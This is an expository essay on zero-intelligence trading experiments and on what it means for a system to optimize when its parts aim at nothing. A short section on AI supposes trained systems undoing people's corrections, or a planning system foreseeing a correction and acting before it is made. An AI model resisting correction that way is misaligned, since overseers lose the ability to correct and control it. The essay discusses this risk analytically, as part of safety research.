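# Can a System Optimize When Its Parts Optimize Nothing?

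## What it means for a system to optimize when its parts do not

A system can reach a nearly optimal result even if none of its parts aims at that result, or at anything else. Economists have studied a milder version of this idea, in which the parts have their own aims, since Adam Smith argued in 1776 that people who pursue only their own interest can make a whole society richer. Later researchers have asked how much of this self-interest is necessary, and people working on artificial intelligence (AI) safety now have a related question about AI systems.

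In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, the economists Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in a market with programs that bid at random. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes one such simulated market, in which six buyers and six sellers were all copies of a single program. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. Each buyer bid a random number between zero and the unit's value to that buyer, and each seller asked a random number between the unit's cost and $200. The programs had no memory and learned nothing, and no trader dropped out for trading badly. The market still captured about 99 percent of the available gains from trade, virtually the same share as a market of students with the same values and costs.

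A gain from trade is the difference between what a unit is worth to its buyer and what it costs its seller. Suppose a unit cost its seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer who values it most. A trade between them creates a gain of $40, and the price only determines how they split it. If the unit goes instead to a buyer who values it at $70, the gain is $10. Allocative efficiency is the gain achieved as a share of the largest gain possible, so here it falls to 25 percent. Gode and Sunder's random bidders made few such mistakes, though one might expect them to make many. Hidden cleverness can't explain this, because Gode and Sunder wrote the bidders' program themselves and knew that it maximized nothing. That leaves the questions of what made the market efficient and in what sense it was optimizing at all.

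### Structure and selection

Gode and Sunder attribute the efficiency largely to the auction's structure, meaning the rules and constraints under which its components interact. A component is any part of a system, such as a trader, a firm, an AI agent, or a single number inside an AI model. The line at a bank is an everyday example of structure. Customers form one line, and whoever is at the front goes to the next free clerk, so no clerk sits idle while somebody waits. This is true whoever the customers are, and nobody in the bank has to want it. If each clerk had a separate line, the same people could end up waiting at one counter while the clerk at the next had nothing to do.

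Selection is a different mechanism, in which some components survive, grow or multiply more than others because of how they perform. The standard illustration comes from the economist Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Plants seem to seek the sunny side of a building, but no leaf has to seek anything, because the leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster and their feeding systems become stronger. Real shoots also bend toward light, but the example does not depend on it. Alchian also imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has gas stations. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the gasoline supplies then move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes too, although no traveler has changed course.

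One way to tell the two mechanisms apart is to check which components remain at the end and how large each has become. The random market ends with the same twelve traders it began with, and none has gained influence over the others. On Alchian's roads, the travelers behave as they did before, but only some of them remain. Changing the outcome therefore requires changing the auction's rules in the market and the conditions of survival on the roads.

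Philosophers drew a similar distinction in work on "invisible-hand explanations", which show how a pattern that looks designed can arise without a designer. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, Nozick (1994) separated filtering processes, which eliminate whatever does not fit a pattern, from equilibrium processes, in which each part adjusts to local conditions and so changes the conditions its neighbors face. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had earlier distinguished mechanisms that add up many people's separate actions from an evolutionary mechanism that screens social institutions and keeps those best adapted to their roles. Neither philosopher's alternative to selection quite covers the random market, because Nozick's parts adjust to their surroundings and Ullmann-Margalit assumed that the people whose actions add up are rational. Random bidders neither adjust nor reason, so structure can apparently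 produce some of its effects with much simpler parts than either account allowed for.

Adding up and filtering are not completely separate mechanisms. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) argued against Ullmann-Margalit that evolutionary explanations of social patterns, if there are any, would only be a special class of adding-up explanations. Nozick noted that the pattern some parts produce by adjusting can filter other parts. Markets plausibly work this way, because the auction's rules affect who makes money today, and money affects who is still trading in ten years. But evidence for one mechanism is not evidence for the other. We can't infer which bidders would outlast the rest from an afternoon of efficient trading among random bidders.

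### Four things "the system optimizes" can mean

The word "optimize" covers several claims of very different strength. In rising order, someone who says that a system optimizes may mean that:

1. its outcome scores high on an outside measure;
2. it returns to such outcomes after a disturbance;
3. its choices fit one utility function;
4. it models the world, plans toward a goal and resists interference.

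A high score is the least demanding of these, because the observer chooses the measure. The AI safety researcher Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives the example of a nail factory judged by its output of nails relative to the cost of its inputs. The choice of measure matters. Allocative efficiency, as Sunder notes, leaves out how the gains are distributed, so a market could score 99 percent while the sellers take almost all the gains. A high score might also be due to chance, or disappear at the first shock.

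Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations, from any starting point within a broad basin and despite perturbations on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at 1.414. Billiard balls also come to rest, but a billiard table does not qualify because moving one of the balls in mid-roll changes where they stop.

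A ball in a valley qualifies, so the definition requires little in the way of aims. The definition also makes optimization a matter of degree. A barrier on the slope will stop the ball, but a larger system that includes a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can cope with the barrier too, though it has new weak points in the robot's wiring and code. The definition is useful for markets and other systems of many components because it applies to the whole system. A tree cut off at the trunk can grow a new one, and Flint argues that no single part of the tree does the optimizing.

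### Expected utility and the coherent maximizer

The claim about utility functions takes more setting up. An agent's utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o given act A, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains.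 Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would rank as before, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it would have 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

A coherent maximizer is an agent whose choices all fit the maximization of one expected utility function. Some sets of choices fit no such function. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to the subject for readers interested in AI, describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No three scores can fit these preferences, because the score for onions would have to be higher than itself. These preferences can also cost money. Starting with a mushroom slice, this person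 pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onions and back to mushrooms, and ends up with the same slice and one penny less.

Inconsistent exchange rates cause similar losses. In another example from the same essay, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 more oranges, at four apples each, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with and no more oranges. The coherence argument that capable agents will be expected utility maximizers builds on losses like these.

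Coherence is a property of outward behavior. The essay's hospital administrator, Robert, wants to save as many lives as a fixed budget allows. If he succeeds, his spending will look roughly as though he had put a price on a life and bought every option below that price, even if he never thought of a figure.

The other qualification is more serious. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which draws on the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The pizza eater, for example, might want most of all to pay a penny to go around in a circle. So saying that a system's choices fit one utility function is informative only if we have first settled what the function may depend on, such as money or the slice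 the person ends up with.

Even with that restriction, a system can be coherent without planning. A lookup table listing the right act for every situation would choose consistently without representing the world or having a goal. A planner represents the world, compares ways to reach a goal, and can treat interference as another obstacle. The tree recovers after being sawed, but a planner might foresee the saw and act to avoid the cut.

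The four meanings run from weaker to stronger, but a system can satisfy a later one and fail an earlier one. An agent that consistently prefers losing money to making it is coherent but does very badly on profit. So showing that a system optimizes in one sense does not by itself show that it optimizes in the others.

### Two claims about AI

Nozick asked, in a footnote about the human self, which decentralized processes inside a person could produce a more or less coherent decision-maker. Two claims about AI offer partial answers for machines. The first is that training selects for coherent maximizers. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the model scores better on its tasks. No parameter aims at anything, but on this claim the resulting models will tend to act as if they maximized a single expected utility function. The second claim is that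 competition among AI systems already in use also produces coherent maximizers, even if no one set out to build them, because companies and governments keep and copy the systems that serve them well and drop the others.

Much of the worry about advanced AI depends on which kind of optimization a system performs when its parts do not optimize. *Defining optimization*, a research group's statement of the problem, attributes the danger of powerful AI systems to their ability to optimize their environment strongly, and admits that a precise definition has been hard to find. If a system merely scores high on a bad measure, the people in charge can change the measure. If it recovers from disturbances, it may also undo some of their corrections, even though no part of it aims to resist them. A system that plans could foresee a correction and act before it is made.

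How to respond to an outcome depends on whether structure or selection produces it. If structure does, new rules for how AI agents deal with one another might change the outcome even if the agents stay the same. If selection does, a developer could build a safe system and still see others displace it, so changing what the competition rewards would be more useful.

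## Simulated markets of traders who bid at random

### Consumers who choose at random

Before Gode and Sunder, the economist Gary Becker had already studied random choice in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). He wanted to find out how much of the law of demand depends on rational consumers. The law of demand is that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Textbooks derive it by assuming that consumers pick the combination of goods they like best among those they can afford. Becker kept this spending limit but had consumers pick at random.

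Suppose a consumer has $100 and coffee costs $10 a bag. The consumer can buy anything from zero to 10 bags and spend the rest on other goods. If every quantity in that range is equally likely, the average purchase is 5 bags. At $20 a bag, the range shrinks to zero to 5 bags, and the average falls to 2.5. A particular consumer may buy more coffee after the price rise, but a large group will almost certainly buy about half as much.

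Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker’s Irrational Consumer*, gives the general formula:

mean quantity = ᾱ × I / p

Here I is income, p is the price, and ᾱ is the average share of income spent on the good, which is one half in the coffee example. Peck shows that the shape of the distribution makes no difference. If consumers with $100 each spend a fifth of their money on coffee on average, they buy an average of 2 bags at $10 and 1 bag at $20, however much individual shares vary. The formula assumes that the average share stays the same when the price changes. But even if the share rose from one half, nobody with $100 could buy more than 5 bags at $20, so everyone would have to spend everything on coffee to keep the average at the 5 bags they bought at $10.

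Becker also considered consumers at the opposite extreme, who stick to what they bought last time if they can. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) describes this case with a price rise and a compensating rise in income. Suppose the price of coffee doubles to $20 a bag and everyone's budget rises from $100 to $150. A person who used to buy 5 bags can carry on as before, and so can anyone who bought fewer. A person who used to buy 8 bags cannot, because 8 bags now cost $160. Some heavy buyers have to cut back and nobody has to buy more, so average purchases of coffee fall.

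The statistician Cosma Shalizi's essay *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) concludes that budgets rather than choices explain the law of demand. The argument holds even if each consumer decides in a different way, as long as none of them can spend money they lack. In the terms used here, that is an effect of structure. Becker's treatment of producers relies instead on selection, because firms that make losses go out of business.

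Becker's result shows that demand is orderly, but not that goods go to the people who value them most. Purchases made at random are no evidence of what anyone values. For this reason, Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer argue that economists who give up rational consumers can still claim that markets are orderly, but not that they are optimal. The economist Israel Kirzner also objected in 1962 that Becker's consumers respond to prices, but that nothing in their behavior explains where those prices come from.

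Gode and Sunder assigned every trader in their markets a value or a cost, so they could calculate the largest possible gains from trade and compare them with the gains achieved. The prices came from the traders' own bids and asks.

### Random traders in a double auction

The double auction was continuous, meaning traders could post prices at any time. Suppose one buyer bids $50, another bids $62, and the lowest ask is $75. If a seller then asks $60, the seller trades with the buyer who bid $62, and the price is $62 because that bid came first. In Gode and Sunder's version, each trade cancelled all other bids and asks, and everyone still trading started again.

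*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the rest of the setup. Traders knew only their own values or costs and had to trade their units in a fixed order. The human traders were graduate business students, who traded for four minutes at a time. The programs had 30 seconds, and the computer chose at random which one made the next offer.

Two kinds of program drew prices at random from 1 to 200. The unconstrained kind could offer any of these prices, even at a loss. The constrained kind followed the same no-loss rule as the random bidders already described, never bidding above value or asking below cost. The difference between the two kinds measures the effect of the no-loss rule, and the difference between the constrained programs and the students measures the effect of everything else people bring to a market, including memory, learning and the wish to make money.

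The idea came from a course on program trading that Sunder taught. His students had written their own trading programs and wanted one from him to compete against. Gode and Sunder wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code. Its market was so efficient that they assumed their software was faulty and spent months looking for errors. They found many, but none that changed the result.

They ran the comparison with five different sets of values and costs. Niu and Parsons (2018), in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, reproduce the mean efficiencies, in percent:

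| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unconstrained | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, no-loss rule | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Students | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

In the first four markets, the efficiency of the no-loss programs was within one percentage point of the students'. In the fifth, the no-loss programs did better by about seven points. Average efficiency across all five markets was 98.7 percent for the no-loss programs, 97.6 for the students and 78.3 for the unconstrained programs. Critics object that avoiding losses is already a kind of rationality, and prices in such markets do not always settle where theory predicts, but neither point changes the efficiency figures.

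The 90 percent that unconstrained programs reached in two of the markets is less impressive than it looks. Traders who ignore losses will sooner or later trade nearly every unit, including those that should stay with their sellers. Suppose three buyers value a unit at $100, $90 and $50, and three sellers have costs of $20, $30 and $70. The total gain is largest, at $140, when the first two buyers buy from the first two sellers. If all six trade, the gain is $120, or 86 percent of that maximum. The score for trading everything depends on how much is lost on the units that should have stayed with their sellers. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) reports a score of 88 percent for one set of values and costs and 56 percent for another. This is probably also why the unconstrained programs' scores vary so much from market to market.

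### One seller and two buyers

Gode and Sunder illustrate the mechanism with a smaller market of one seller, who can produce a unit for $7, and two buyers, who value it at $19 and $13. If the $19 buyer gets the unit, the gain is $12, the largest possible. If the $13 buyer gets it, the gain is $6, so efficiency is 50 percent.

Now all three traders make random offers under the no-loss rule, in simultaneous rounds. The seller asks between $7 and $20, the $19 buyer bids between $0 and $19, and the $13 buyer bids between $0 and $13. If the higher bid meets or exceeds the ask, that bidder gets the unit and trading stops. Otherwise, all three draw again.

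The $19 buyer bids above $13 in 6 rounds out of 19, and the $13 buyer can never match such a bid. These bids average $16, and 9/13 of the seller's possible asks are below that, so the $19 buyer wins with such a bid in 6/19 × 9/13, or about 22 percent, of all rounds. In the other 13 rounds out of 19, both buyers draw their bids from the same range, zero to $13, so they are equally likely to win, and each does so in about 6 percent of all rounds. In total, the $19 buyer wins about 28 percent of rounds and the $13 buyer about 6 percent. The other two thirds end without a trade.

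Since the traders keep going until somebody wins, only the ratio between the two buyers matters. The exact odds are 50 to 11, so the $19 buyer gets the unit about 82 percent of the time. Expected efficiency is then

0.82 × 100 + 0.18 × 50 ≈ 91 percent.

If we drop the no-loss rule and let all three traders draw from zero to $20, the two buyers behave identically, so each gets the unit half the time. Expected efficiency is 75 percent.

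The extra 16 points come from the no-loss rule making bids informative. A buyer who can't bid above the unit's value will, on average, bid less if that value is low. The auction then sorts the buyers by their bids, without any trader needing to know that this is happening. The rule can't be helping by blocking harmful trades, because both buyers value the unit at more than it costs, so no possible trade in this market destroys value.

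The sorting makes mistakes, but they tend to be either rare or small. If the second buyer valued the unit at $18 instead of $13, that buyer would get it about 45 percent of the time, but each mistake would lose only $1 of the possible $12, so expected efficiency would be about 96 percent. If the value were $8, the mistake would lose $11 but happen less than 1 percent of the time, so expected efficiency would be above 99 percent. Expected efficiency is close to its lowest when the second buyer's value is $13.

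### Why the gains climb

With more traders, a second effect becomes important. Under the no-loss rule, a trade requires that

value ≥ bid ≥ ask ≥ cost,

so the unit must be worth at least as much to its buyer as it costs its seller. Every trade therefore adds to the total gains or leaves them unchanged. The offers are random, but the total can only rise, and with enough rounds it keeps rising until no buyer and seller who could gain from a trade are left. The process resembles a search that tries random changes and keeps only the ones that do no harm. Unconstrained traders have no such guarantee. In the six-trader example, they might move a unit from the seller whose cost is $70 to the buyer who values it at $50, which reduces the total by $20.

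This kind of climb can stop below the top. If the $13 buyer gets the only unit, the total is $6, and no further trade can raise it because the traders can't resell. Gode and Sunder excluded resale deliberately, because many services and perishable goods are hard to resell and because, with resale and enough time, efficiency would always reach 100 percent, which would leave nothing to study.

The economists Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had proved a general version of that last point in 1975, for what they called the B-process. Traders make random proposals, nobody accepts a trade that would leave them worse off, and everyone may trade again as often as they like. Under these conditions the economy must converge to a Pareto optimal allocation, one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders'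 protection under zero intelligence behavior*, describe the B-process as the first use, to their knowledge, of random traders who avoid losses, although the name "zero intelligence" came later.

With resale in the small market, the $13 buyer who now owns the unit would ask a random price between $13 and $20, while the $19 buyer would keep bidding between zero and $19. The bid would meet the ask in about 13.5 percent of rounds, so the resale would take seven or eight rounds on average, and the chance of it taking more than 50 is below one in a thousand. The $19 buyer would end up with the unit no matter who bought it first.

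The theorem assumes that trades have no side effects on other people. If a sale benefits the buyer and the seller by $5 each but costs a neighbor $30, both parties will accept it and the total will fall. The theorem also describes only where the process ends up, not how long it takes. Two traders and one unit need only a few rounds, but an economy with thousands of goods might need far more proposals than anyone has time to make.

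### What each rule contributes

According to Sunder, a market can lose gains from trade in three ways: traders make trades that lose money, they miss profitable trades, or the wrong people trade. The no-loss rule prevents the first, and repeated rounds deal with the second. If one buyer values a unit at $1 and one seller can produce it for nothing, a random bid is at least as high as a random ask only half the time, so an auction that stopped after one round would have an expected efficiency of 50 percent.

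The hardest loss to remove occurs when the wrong people trade, as when the $13 buyer displaces the $19 buyer. In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?*, Gode and Sunder (1997) explain high efficiency by the rules that limit this loss, and Sunder's later account gives figures for adding the rules one at a time. Suppose one buyer values a unit at $1 and n others each value it at a smaller amount, β. If the unit goes to a buyer picked at random, one of the others gets it with probability n/(n + 1). When n is large, this is almost certain, and efficiency falls to about β, which could be close to zero.

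Now suppose the unit goes to the highest bidder and bids are binding. In a large crowd of random bidders, somebody will bid almost exactly β. The $1 buyer's bid beats that with a probability of 1 − β, so expected efficiency is

(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β².

This is 91 percent when β is 0.1 or 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 75 percent when β is 0.5. A rule about who wins has raised the minimum from zero to 75 percent, even though the bidders are as random as before. The same trade-off applies as in the small market, where mistakes are either rare or cause little loss.

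Sunder's full model has random traders on both sides. One buyer has a value of 1 and one seller has a cost of 0. There is also an unlimited supply of other buyers with value β and other sellers with cost 1 − α. For any α and β between 0 and 1, expected efficiency never falls below about 80 percent. This minimum is higher than in the one-sided auction because an inefficient sale now requires both the best buyer's bid and the best seller's ask to be lower than β. Collecting many bids and asks before matching them also raises efficiency, because a low-value buyer can't then win just by bidding first, but prices take longer to emerge.

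These floors hold only under particular sets of rules, and a small change can remove them. Gode and Sunder erased all bids and asks after each trade, which they described as a simplification. LiCalzi and colleagues tested this rule with 200 random no-loss traders in 500 simulated sessions. Mean efficiency was 91.0 percent with the rule and 49.7 percent when unfilled offers stayed in place until the end of the session. The worst session with the rule, at 75.9 percent, was more efficient than the best session without it, at 68.4 percent.

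Wiping offers helps because it gives traders another chance. Without it, each trader in this simulation named one random price and could not change it, so a buyer who happened to bid far too low might never trade. LiCalzi and colleagues found that wiping offers only some of the time can work about as well. But many real exchanges keep unfilled orders on their books, so it would be wrong to conclude that every double auction is efficient with random traders. The auction has to let these traders try repeatedly, whereas a human trader could revise a bad offer without such a rule.

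Gode and Sunder's work on price ceilings provides another test by changing a rule while keeping the traders the same. In one set of simulations, the seller's cost was zero and the buyers' values were $1 and $0.40. With no ceiling, efficiency was about 91 percent. When the auction rejected all bids above a ceiling of $0.40, efficiency fell to about 55 percent. This rule excluded 60 percent of the high-value buyer's bids and none of the low-value buyer's, so the low-value buyer got the unit in roughly 70 percent of cases. When the auction instead lowered any bid above the ceiling to $0.40, efficiency stayed at about 91 percent, so the loss came from how the auction enforced the ceiling.

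A price ceiling can also raise efficiency when the inefficient trader is a high-cost seller rather than a low-value buyer. In a similar market, a ceiling below that seller's cost excludes the seller and raises efficiency from about 91 percent to 100 percent.

The same paper used random traders to explain a puzzle in experiments with people. Standard theory predicts that a price ceiling above the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand, makes no difference. In the laboratory, while the market is still settling, such a ceiling lowers early prices, which then rise during the trading period, and moves some profit from sellers to buyers. Economists had attributed these effects to changes in the traders' strategies. Gode and Sunder's random traders, who had no strategies, reproduced five of the seven effects that the experiments had found. The exceptions were a temporary jump in prices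 after the ceiling is lifted, which seems to depend on traders having memory, and lasting differences in bargaining skill, which identical programs can't have.

Sunder calls this structural rationality. Some of the intelligence that economists attribute to traders appears to be in the rules. The simulations support this well for markets with fixed private values, no resale and plenty of chances to trade, but less well for markets that are linked to one another. Sunder reports that efficiency declines when traders hold inventories between markets, because the discipline of each market weakens.

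### Random orders on a real exchange

Nobody can measure allocative efficiency on a stock exchange, because nobody knows what each share is worth to each trader. But random-order models also predict quantities that can be observed. In *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets* (2005), J. Doyne Farmer, Paolo Patelli and Ilija Zovko tested one such model on 11 stocks from the London Stock Exchange. In their model, orders arrive at random and wait on the book until another order matches them or the trader cancels them. They measured how often each kind of order arrived for each stock, then used those rates to predict the spread, which is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, and the rate of price diffusion, which is how quickly the price wanders from where it was.

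The model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in spreads among the stocks and 76 percent of the variation in diffusion rates. That is a strong result for a model without strategy, though 11 stocks is a small sample. However, the model takes order rates as inputs, and people with strategies produced those rates. The study supports the claim that, once we know how fast orders arrive, the rules of the exchange largely determine the spread, and we need to know little about why people placed the orders. It provides no evidence that the shares went to those who valued them most.

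### Which kind of optimization this is

Gode and Sunder's auctions clearly optimize in the weakest of the four senses, a high score on an outside measure. Whether they also return to good outcomes after a disturbance depends on resale. Without it, a unit that wrongly goes to the $13 buyer stays there. The next trading period may be better, but only because the experimenter hands out new units. The B-process does recover. If someone took the unit from the $19 buyer at any point and gave it to the $13 buyer, random offers would eventually bring it back, just as Flint's program returns to 1.414 after someone overwrites its guess. So a system whose parts choose at random can satisfy Flint's definition if its rules allow mistakes to be reversed.

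Becker's consumers optimize in the third sense, making choices that fit one utility function, but only on average. Peck points out that their mean purchases are exactly those of someone maximizing a standard utility function, under which the share of income spent on coffee is the same at every price. The individual consumers follow no such function and may buy 9 bags one week and none the next. The auction isn't consistent either. With the same seller and the same two buyers, it gives the unit to the $19 buyer in some runs and the $13 buyer in others, whereas an agent maximizing total gains would choose the $19 buyer every time.

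None of these systems optimizes in the fourth sense. The auction has no model of its traders and can't plan. When a $0.40 ceiling shut out most of the better buyer's bids, efficiency fell by more than a third, and neither the auction nor the traders did anything to get around it.

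## Experiments that compare random traders with people

A market can be efficient at almost any price, because the price of a trade only determines how the buyer and seller split the gain. But economists also want to explain prices. In 1962 Vernon Smith reported that people in a double auction soon trade close to the equilibrium price, although none of them knows what it is. Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues (2023), in *Competitive market behavior*, found the same with more than 1,700 people in 104 markets. Prices usually started below equilibrium, but they converged after a handful of trading periods. Buyers were at first more aggressive than sellers.

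Gode and Sunder reported that random traders' prices, like people's, approach equilibrium during a trading period. Later researchers found that the process is mostly not the same as it is with people.

### Why random prices seem to converge

Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, explain the random traders' prices with an example market. The buyers' values are 140, 125, 110, 95, 80, 65, 50 and so on, and the sellers' costs are 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and so on. If the most profitable remaining pair always trades next, the first price can be anything from 30 to 140. The sixth trade is between a buyer with a value of 65 and a seller with a cost of 55, so its price must be between 55 and 65. Trading then stops, because the next buyer's value of 50 is below the next seller's cost of 60. The equilibrium price is 55 to 60, so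 the last trade must be near it.

Economists call this sequence the Marshallian path, after Alfred Marshall. Random traders follow it loosely, because buyers with high values tend to bid high and sellers with low costs tend to ask low, which makes them the most likely to trade early. Prices therefore move closer to equilibrium during a period, even though no trader learns. In 1,000 simulated periods, Brewer and colleagues found that the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) was 531 for all prices and 152 for the final prices of each period, so typical distances from the mean were about 23 and 12. When the next period starts, prices are as scattered as they were at the start of the previous one.

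### A market that never runs down

To find out whether people's prices converge for the same reason, Brewer and colleagues designed a market without a Marshallian path. The experimenters privately offered to buy units from each buyer at set prices, such as 140 for one unit. The buyer could buy a unit from another participant, sell it to the experimenters for 140, and keep the difference. Once a buyer had used an offer, or two minutes had passed, the software gave the same offer to another buyer. It recycled the sellers' costs in the same way, so there was always a buyer with a value of 140 and a seller with a cost of 30, and the range of possible prices never narrowed. The participants did not know about the recycling.

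Brewer and colleagues ran three sessions of two to three hours, each with 16 Caltech undergraduates who kept a share of their profits in cash. They changed the values and costs during each session without telling anyone. They also ran random no-loss traders under the same conditions, for 1.4 to 1.8 million trades per set of values and costs. The table shows mean prices, with variances in brackets, for the five stretches of trading that they divided into batches.

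| Stretch of trading | Simple equilibrium | People, first 100 trades | People, last batch | Random traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1, start | 55–60 | 81.2 (85.5) | 63.4 (6.5) | 78.3 (675) |
| Session 2, start | 55–60 | 85.1 (55.0) | 75.9 (8.7) | 95.0 (1,657) |
| Session 2, after change | 180–185 | 159.5 (167.3) | 172.5 (77.7) | 169.6 (964) |
| Session 3, start | 80–85 | 114.3 (97.1) | 104.2 (9.3) | 118.2 (1,650) |
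| Session 3, after change | 205–210 | 183.9 (245.1) | 197.4 (5.7) | 193.5 (1,017) |

In every stretch, people's prices drew closer together and moved toward the equilibrium. The random traders' prices did neither. In session 1, the variance of their prices started at about eight times that of the students' first 100 trades and stayed near that level, while the students' variance fell by a factor of 13. The pattern was the same in all three sessions, though that is a small sample. People must therefore be doing something more than following the no-loss rule and the auction's rules, but Brewer and colleagues leave open what it is.

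The students' prices did not settle exactly at the simple equilibrium, though. Sessions 1 and 2 both began with a simple equilibrium of 55 to 60, but prices ended the first stretch at about 63 in Session 1 and 76 in Session 2. Brewer and colleagues account for the difference with a velocity-adjusted equilibrium, which counts each value and cost as many times as it came up during trading.

Suppose there are two offers for buyers, worth 100 and 60, and two for sellers, with costs of 50 and 80. At any one moment, supply equals demand at any price from 60 to 80. But participants use the most profitable offers first, so those offers come up more often. Say that in an hour the buyers' offer of 100 comes up 10 times, the cost of 50 six times and the cost of 80 five times. Ten purchases then require at least four sales at a cost of 80, so the price has to be 80. In session 2, buyers' best offers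 were more profitable than in session 1, which would have made them circulate faster and raised the price.

The adjusted equilibrium also comes close to the random traders' average prices. In the first three rows where the simple equilibrium fails badly, which are those at the start of each session, the adjusted equilibrium is 80, 90 and 110, and the average prices are 78, 95 and 118. Brewer and colleagues find this puzzling, since these prices never converge on anything. Plausibly, the values, costs and rules largely determine the average price, while the narrowing of prices around it depends on the traders. The adjusted equilibrium is weak as a theory because it depends on which offers the traders used, so nobody can calculate it until trading is over.

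### Markets in which the average is wrong

Random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium even in an ordinary market, without recycling. Cliff and Bruten's *Zero is Not Enough* (1997) showed that this happens when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that simple probability theory predicts the size of the error.

The extreme case is a flat supply curve, where every seller has the same cost. Suppose ten sellers can each produce one unit for $50 and five buyers each value a unit at $100. Half the sellers will sell nothing, so competition should push the price down to $50. But the no-loss rule prevents random sellers from asking less than $50, so every error is upward. If traders meet in pairs and draw new offers until a bid meets an ask, the successful asks average about $67 and the successful bids about $83. If the price is equally likely to be either, it averages $75, halfway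 between cost and value, no matter how many sellers are idle. In Gode and Sunder's markets, by contrast, errors above and below the equilibrium price roughly cancel out, which is why Cliff and Bruten call the apparent convergence an artifact of the experimental setup.

Cliff and Bruten then looked for the least learning that would fix the problem. Their "zero-intelligence-plus" trader, or ZIP, adjusts its profit margin in response to the market. Hanifan, Watson and colleagues (2021) describe the rule in *Time Matters*. A buyer with a value of $100 and a margin of 20 percent bids $80. If somebody else bids $85, the program cuts its margin a little and bids slightly more next time. Sellers do the reverse, so in the market with ten sellers, those who see a lower ask keep reducing their own, and the price moves toward $50. ZIP traders don't model other traders or make plans, yet their prices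 were significantly closer to people's prices than random traders' prices were. Hanifan and colleagues report that when Das and colleagues put programs and people in the same market in 2001, ZIP was one of two designs that outperformed the people.

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat measured how widely prices scatter within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for random no-loss traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs using a learning rule of Gjerstad's. These programs estimate from past bids and asks how likely each possible offer is to succeed, then make the one with the highest expected profit. This rule is much more complex than ZIP, so the result shows that learning can reproduce the price scatter seen with people, but not how little learning is enough. The figure for people comes from their sixth to fifteenth periods,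 when they had some practice, which would not help random traders.

Gjerstad and Shachat imagine a grain exchange where the first buyer of the day pays $624 for a contract, the next pays $371, the third $736, and so on until the last pays $514, which is near equilibrium. The next day, prices swing widely again. They doubt that anyone would say this price had converged. Their disagreement with Gode and Sunder is partly about what "converged" means, since Sunder also reports that random traders' prices vary more than people's.

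Scattered prices matter to traders even when efficiency is high. LiCalzi and colleagues compared each trader's profit with what that trader would have earned at the equilibrium price, ignoring any excess. In their simulations with 200 random traders, the market achieved 91 percent of the possible gains, but by this measure traders received only 71 percent of their equilibrium profits. The other 20 percentage points went to traders who would not have earned them at the equilibrium price, such as a buyer who happened to meet a seller with a low ask.

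### Whose rule is the no-loss rule?

The no-loss rule made Gode and Sunder's random markets much more efficient, but there is disagreement about whether market structure or the traders' behavior explains the improvement. The answer depends on whether the rule is part of the market or a description of how the traders behave.

Gode and Sunder called the rule against trading at a loss a budget constraint, which the market imposes because traders who lose money could not settle their accounts. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that a budget and a value are different things. Suppose a buyer has $500 and values a unit at $100. The market's organizers can reject a bid of $600 because the buyer can't pay it. To prevent a bid of $120, they would have to know what the unit is worth to the buyer, which is private, or make sure the buyer arrives with no more than $100. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that this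 would require interrogations, searches and confiscation.

They also show what the rule amounts to. A buyer who starts with M dollars and pays b for a unit worth v ends up with M − b dollars and the unit. This is at least as good as not trading if

M − b + v ≥ M, which is the same as b ≤ v.

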